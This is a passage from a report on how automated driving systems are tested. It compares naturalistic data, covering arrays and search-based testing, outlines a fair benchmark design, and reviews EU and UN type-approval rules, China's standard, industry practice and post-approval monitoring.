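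Preparation costs matter less the more often the data or model is reused. Recordings that cost €1 million add €10,000 to each test campaign if a company uses them for 100 software versions. An input model remains usable as long as the operational design domain stays the same, but a surrogate or classifier trained on the driving system may need retraining after an update. If a comparison covers only one version of one system, counting preparation therefore makes naturalistic data look expensive, and leaving it out makes surrogate-assisted search look cheap.

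### Whether a single ranking is the right goal

One defence of the existing studies is that the methods do different jobs. *Comparing two systematic approaches for testing automated driving* describes combinatorial testing as a way to identify interactions between parameters that lead to harm, within preset value ranges, and search-based testing as a way to find the values that cause critical situations. Some of the kinds of method that Schütt and colleagues distinguish do not compete, because one turns recordings into logical scenarios and another picks values from the ranges in those scenarios.

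This is a good argument against a single ranking, but a company still has to divide one budget between the methods. To do that sensibly, it needs to know how well each method does each job and at what cost. Separate scores would provide that information without requiring an overall winner.

The other defence is that better tools are making comparisons easier. Much of the difficulty used to be the engineering work of connecting a simulator, a driving system and an algorithm. *OpenSBT* (Sorokin, Munaro and colleagues, 2023) is open-source software that lets a researcher replace the simulator, the system under test, the fitness function or the search algorithm without rebuilding the rest. Engineers at the car-parts maker DENSO used it to compare several evolutionary algorithms on an emergency-braking system. *Drivora* (2026) is another shared infrastructure for search-based testing.

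The 2025 and 2026 studies of multiple simulators both use OpenSBT, and *SimFusion* runs all its competing methods on the same search code. This rules out differences in programming quality as an explanation for the results. OpenSBT also lets a user replace the whole search routine, so a covering array or a sample from a traffic distribution could probably run through the same interface. But the two examples in the *OpenSBT* paper each have three parameters and use only searches. Researchers using shared software must also still choose the parameter ranges, the budget and how much effort to spend on each baseline.

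### A design for a fair comparison

A fair comparison would use a complete, recent driving system that processes sensor data, and its developers would keep the software unchanged throughout. If the system is good, crashes will be rare, which makes the test of the methods realistic. The organisers would also prepare a second version with planted faults and record the conditions that trigger each one, so that they know where that version fails without running a full grid.

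Both versions would face the same logical scenarios, perhaps ten, including cut-ins, braking vehicles, crossing pedestrians and turns across oncoming traffic. Each scenario would have six to ten parameters, with an exposure figure and a joint distribution taken from recorded traffic. Choosing the scenarios is hard. In Virginia Tech's *Researchers work to create the ultimate driver's test for automated vehicles* (2026), the data scientist Feng Guo describes the challenge as selecting statistically relevant cases that represent everything a car might encounter. The organisers should publish why they chose their scenarios, give half the recordings to the competing teams and keep the other half to calculate the true crash rate.

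Calculating that rate takes many simulation runs. To measure a rate of one crash per 100,000 scenarios to within 10%, plain sampling needs about 384 crashes, which would take about 38 million runs. At five minutes per run, 1,000 simulators would take more than four months. Accepting an error of 30% would cut this to about two weeks.

The entries should include samples from the traffic distribution, covering arrays, quasi-random tests, a genetic algorithm, Bayesian optimisation and importance sampling, with uniform random tests as the baseline. Specialists in each method, all given the same allowance, would tune it on a different driving system and then fix its settings.

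Every team would get the same total budget in money, to cover both engineers' time and simulation. If a simulator costs €1 an hour and an engineer €80, a 40-hour week spent on an input model costs as much as 3,200 hours of simulation. The organisers should run the comparison at a small, a medium and a large budget, and report the cost both if the preparation is used once and if it is spread over ten uses.

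The organisers would run each method 20 times with new random seeds, using shuffled arrays for the combinatorial entries. They would rerun every reported failure ten times and record how often it recurred. Rerunning every pass would take far more computation, but Amini and colleagues trained classifiers that identified flaky tests from a single run, with F1 scores of 0.82 to 0.96, so the organisers could use such classifiers to flag doubtful passes and rerun only those.

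The methods would receive four separate scores:

- Rate error: the difference between the method's estimate of the crash rate and the reference rate. A method that gives no estimate gets no score here.
- Kinds of failure: the number of distinct kinds found, using categories fixed beforehand and judges who do not know which method found which failure.
- Failure-region coverage: the Coverage Inverted Distance from the parking experiment, calculated on the faulty version. The organisers can get the known failures by drawing random points inside the trigger conditions and keeping those that fail.
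- Plausible share: the share of reported failures that recur, obey limits on how vehicles can move, and would have been avoided by a careful model driver. The organisers would rerun a sample in a second detailed simulator and report that result separately.

| Result | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| Samples from traffic have the lowest rate error once the cost of the data is included | Favours naturalistic data for estimating risk |
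| Covering arrays find the most kinds of failure, with little spread between shuffled versions | Favours designed sets for systematic checks |
| A search finds more kinds of plausible failure than random tests and covering arrays, on both versions | Favours adaptive search for finding faults |
| Importance sampling matches the reference rate at much lower cost, without missing a crash type | Favours combining search with traffic data |
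| Uniform random tests score within the spread of the best method | The other methods do not repay their preparation |

Comparing the methods on both versions of the system would also test Klück and colleagues' advice to use search during development and combinatorial sets for the final assessment. If they are right, search should do best on the version with planted faults, and covering arrays should find more kinds of failure on the unmodified one. If search also did best on the unmodified version after reruns and plausibility checks, a team with a mature system would have good reason to spend more of its final testing budget on search.

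## How regulators and companies use the three kinds of test

Companies already want to sell and operate automated cars, so the authorities that approve the cars can't wait for a fair comparison of the three kinds of test. The EU lists a minimum set of scenarios and makes the manufacturer responsible for adding others. The UN rules adopted in June 2026 leave more of the choice to the manufacturer, which must justify the scenarios it chooses.

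### The EU's minimum set of scenarios

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) governs type approval, in which an authority certifies a vehicle model before sale, for the driving systems of fully automated vehicles. It covers vehicles that operate in a predefined area or drive a fixed route between two points, and automated valet parking. Its minimum set of scenarios is a designed test set that includes lane changes, turns across traffic, braking lead vehicles, cut-ins, crossing pedestrians and cyclists, and motorway entries. A scenario applies only if it falls within the system's operational design domain.

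For several scenarios, the regulation also supplies the test oracle. The system must avoid a collision with a vehicle that cuts in if the time-to-collision at that moment is above

v / (2β) + ρ + τ/2,

where v is the closing speed, β is the hardest braking the rule assumes, ρ is the delay before braking starts, and τ is the time it takes to reach full strength. For a vehicle whose passengers all wear seat belts, these are 6 m/s², 0.1 seconds and 0.3 seconds. At a closing speed of 60 km/h, the limit is 1.64 seconds, or a gap of about 27 m. The rule applies only if the other vehicle was visible for at least 0.72 seconds before it cut in.

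A driver who took one second to react and then braked just as hard would need 2.54 seconds, so the regulation requires more of the system than that driver could do. It is more lenient for shuttles with standing passengers, who could fall if the vehicle braked hard. For these shuttles it assumes braking of only 2.4 m/s², which raises the limit to 3.63 seconds. A shuttle that hit a car cutting in 50 m ahead at that closing speed would not break this rule.

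The system must also avoid hitting a lead vehicle that brakes as hard as it can, unless another vehicle has cut in. The system therefore fails if it was following too closely to stop in time, even if it braked as hard as it could. When a pedestrian steps out from behind an obstacle, the regulation allows a collision if the system reduces the impact speed by at least 20 km/h.

The approval authority chooses the parameter values for the tests and can add scenarios, so a carmaker can't tune its software to a fully known list. Simulation alone is not enough, and the authority must conduct or witness a minimum set of tests on a track and on the road. The regulation requires these tests to give "sufficient test coverage" but does not define "sufficient". A covering array would give auditors a definition they could check. With four parameters of three values each, nine track tests could cover every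 pair of values, while testing every combination would take 81.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), an amendment from March 2026, adds a more detailed list for automated valet parking. The system may drive no faster than 30 km/h and must avoid hitting anything in its path, without the time-to-collision limits that apply on roads. One test places the "smallest relevant object" at up to eight spots, such as behind a curve on a ramp. The manufacturer specifies this object, which the amendment defines as the smallest vulnerable road user that the system can detect. A system that couldn't detect a crawling toddler might therefore pass with a larger dummy, though hitting the toddler would still break the general ban on collisions.

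### What the manufacturer has to add

Beyond the minimum set, the manufacturer must generate scenarios that cover reasonably foreseeable critical situations and document how it did so. The 2022 regulation describes a data-based approach, in which the manufacturer identifies and classifies scenarios in recorded data, and a knowledge-based approach, in which experts work out systematically what could go wrong. For ordinary traffic, the regulation suggests combining the objects and events found in the operational design domain, much as a tester builds an input model for a combinatorial set. Its example lists ten events involving other vehicles and six involving cyclists.

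The manufacturer must support its parameter ranges with evidence such as recorded driving or accident data, but the values in critical scenarios should not be limited to those already in databases. This leaves room for adaptive search, although the regulation does not name it. Anyone who uses search results as evidence must also meet the regulation's conditions for simulators, one of which is that a simulation with random elements must give the same result when repeated. The CARLA set-up that Osikowicz and colleagues tested would probably fail this condition, because repeated runs soon diverged.

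The regulation does not require a particular coverage figure or prescribe how to measure coverage. The authority may assess coverage and set minimum thresholds, but it reviews the manufacturer's safety argument only through spot checks.

The regulation requires the manufacturer to show that the system does not increase crash risk compared with manually driven vehicles, both overall and in each safety-relevant scenario. A footnote gives an indicative figure of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, or one death every 10 million hours, but a manufacturer may use another measure if it can justify it.

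At the average speed of 25 miles per hour that Kalra and Paddock assumed, one death in 10 million hours is 0.4 deaths per 100 million miles, well under half the current US rate. Showing this with 95% confidence by driving alone would take 30 million hours without a death, or about 34 years for a hundred cars driving day and night.

A manufacturer could instead estimate the rate from scenario tests weighted by exposure, as Op den Camp and de Gelder propose. To meet the requirement for each scenario, it would also need the corresponding figure for human drivers, so tests from a covering array or a search are not enough without data on real traffic.

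### The UN rules and China's standard

In June 2026 the UN's vehicle-regulation forum adopted global rules for automated driving that China, the EU, Britain, the US, Canada and Japan had developed together, according to Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026). The rules are set out in Global Technical Regulation No. 26 and UN Regulation 185, which fall under two separate international agreements. Countries that have signed the agreement covering Global Technical Regulation No. 26 are expected to start adopting all or part of that regulation, and to notify the forum if they can't, according to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026).

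GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarizes the main requirements of the proposal put to the vote. The manufacturer must have a safety management system (company-wide procedures for managing risk) and must test in simulation, on tracks and on real roads. It must also submit a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the system can perform the whole driving task safely. After the cars go into service, it must monitor and report on how they perform.

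According to GlobalAutoRegs, Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, told the forum in March that the drafts relied more on the management system, the safety case and monitoring than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria. The law firm Sidley notes in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) that the draft did not prescribe a single performance figure. The choice of scenarios is therefore largely up to the manufacturer, which could use recorded traffic, a combinatorial design or a search as long as it can defend the choice.

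That flexibility makes sense because nobody has shown that one kind of test is best. But it also means that two manufacturers could submit very different evidence for similar cars, and an authority would have to judge both without a common scale. Guidance might narrow the differences. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026) describes a draft meant to explain what evidence manufacturers should provide and help authorities apply the rules consistently. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the working group also expects at least two rounds of amendments to the rules.

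China released a mandatory national standard in August 2026, effective July 1, 2027. It applies to Level 3 systems, which can ask a driver to take over, and Level 4 systems, which need no driver within their operational design domain, but not to automated parking. China Daily's *Safety standard unveiled for autonomous driving systems* (2026) reports that manufacturers must carry out simulation, field and road tests. Its account of the ministry's announcement includes no list of scenarios and no coverage or crash-rate figure. The standard itself may be more specific, because the ministry said in June that it would build on the global rules with more detailed technical requirements.

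### How companies choose and judge their tests

For the July 2026 study *In the Driver's Seat*, researchers interviewed nine practitioners from nine companies in six countries, for about an hour each. Seven were existing contacts of the researchers, so the sample may not represent the industry. The companies' scenarios came from standards and regulations, expert knowledge, recorded driving and automatic generation. Test plans depended on the function being tested, the available data and how mature the software was. For example, a parking function and a motorway function needed different scenarios and criteria.

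The participants had no established way to tell when scenarios were realistic enough or when coverage was sufficient. One warned that scenarios generated by optimisation or AI can become unrepresentative of real driving. Two used performance and coverage measures to decide whether to keep testing, and two relied partly on experience when the answer was unclear. Time and money also limited the amount of testing. One company released software in stages, each with a mileage target.

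One participant said that certification scenarios establish a minimum level of performance, while comparison with human driving statistics sets a higher standard. The EU regulation has the same two levels, a list of scenarios and a risk comparison. The participants reported no generally effective method for deciding what counts as safe enough overall. Rare failures that engineers couldn't reproduce were another unsolved problem. They matter for adaptive search because they are hard to investigate.

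*From Research to Practice* (Song, Nouri and colleagues, 2026) studied a single carmaker in more detail. The paper does not name the company, though two of its four authors work at Volvo Cars. Four practitioners wrote 12 questions about testing, and five rated them for importance and urgency. The two highest-rated questions, at 4.4 out of 5 each, were how end-to-end systems change testing and how to argue that the testing of such systems is complete. In these systems, neural networks learn to turn sensor data into driving decisions without separately designed stages.

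The team found 1,389 candidate papers on these questions and kept 17. Sixteen proposed ways to generate dangerous scenarios, and only one dealt with completeness. The search covered only end-to-end systems, so it does not show that research on completeness is this scarce in general. It suggests that researchers have concentrated on finding failures in these systems, while the company also needs to know when it has looked for them thoroughly enough.

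Twenty-one practitioners then discussed the 17 papers. They generally preferred methods that used real data or kept scenarios plausible in other ways. They valued a method that calculates the hardest situation a car could still handle, because performance differences are clearest near that limit. They doubted the realism of two reinforcement-learning methods that search for violated requirements, and of one that alters the pixels of camera images. But a method that prints a misleading pattern on a pedestrian's T-shirt seemed highly relevant to them, because they had seen clothing colours cause a system to miss pedestrians partly or entirely.

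The company already combines recorded data with search, using techniques similar to subset simulation, which estimates the probability of a rare failure in steps. The tester sets a series of danger thresholds, such as shorter and shorter times-to-collision, so that about a tenth of the runs at each step reach the next threshold. New runs then start from the most dangerous previous ones. If six steps each have a probability of one in ten, the failure has a probability of one in a million. At 1,000 runs per step, this takes 6,000 runs, while 6,000 ordinary random runs would have only a 0.6% chance of producing even one failure. The practitioners said that such techniques struggle when scenarios have many parameters.

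Other methods didn't fit the company's tools. An evolutionary search needs to change scenarios freely, but many of the company's scenarios are replays of recorded drives that engineers can't freely change. Several methods also chain together so many models that connecting them to existing software would take considerable work. Song and colleagues report that the practitioners wanted a common framework for comparing methods, so the lack of fair comparisons is a practical problem for companies as well as a research gap.

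### Testing that continues after approval

Under the 2022 regulation, EU manufacturers must notify authorities without delay of any crash that causes an injury needing medical help, sets off an airbag, or does damage above a certain threshold. They have a month to report certain other problems they need to fix. Every year they must also show that the system's performance on the road is consistent with the pre-approval assessment, and report any new safety-relevant scenarios they have identified.

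The UN rules have a similar monitoring requirement, so that authorities can assess how the cars perform in real traffic (UN News, 2026). Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* describes the reports as a regulatory feedback loop. The case for monitoring is strong because some of the missing evidence can come only from cars in service, including how other drivers behave around an automated car and which situations the manufacturer's scenario collection lacked.

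In *A Laboratory on the Road*, Magnus Eriksson of Lund University (2026) argues that the EU's approach removes the boundary between testing and deployment and makes the public the subjects of a continuously extended laboratory. In Eriksson's view, type approval never resolves the uncertainty about how automated driving systems behave, and authorities and manufacturers keep adjusting the rules and the technology after the cars are on the market.

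The EU's indicative death rate supports the point about uncertainty. Since 2022, EU rules have capped registrations of a fully automated vehicle type at 1,500 a year, and the 2026 amendment lifts the cap only for valet parking. If 1,500 cars each drove 12 hours a day, they would take about four and a half years to complete 30 million hours. Even if they caused deaths at twice the indicative rate, there would be a 27% chance of no deaths in their first year.

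Resolving the uncertainty before approval would take even longer because test fleets are usually smaller. The realistic alternatives are to keep automated cars off the road or to limit how much harm an undiscovered fault can do. The cap limits that harm but also slows the collection of evidence. Authorities can learn faster from events that are more common than deaths. The EU's definition of a reportable occurrence includes emergency manoeuvres that prevented a collision. A fleet of 1,500 cars could produce enough of these in a year to show whether the manufacturer's scenario tests predicted them.
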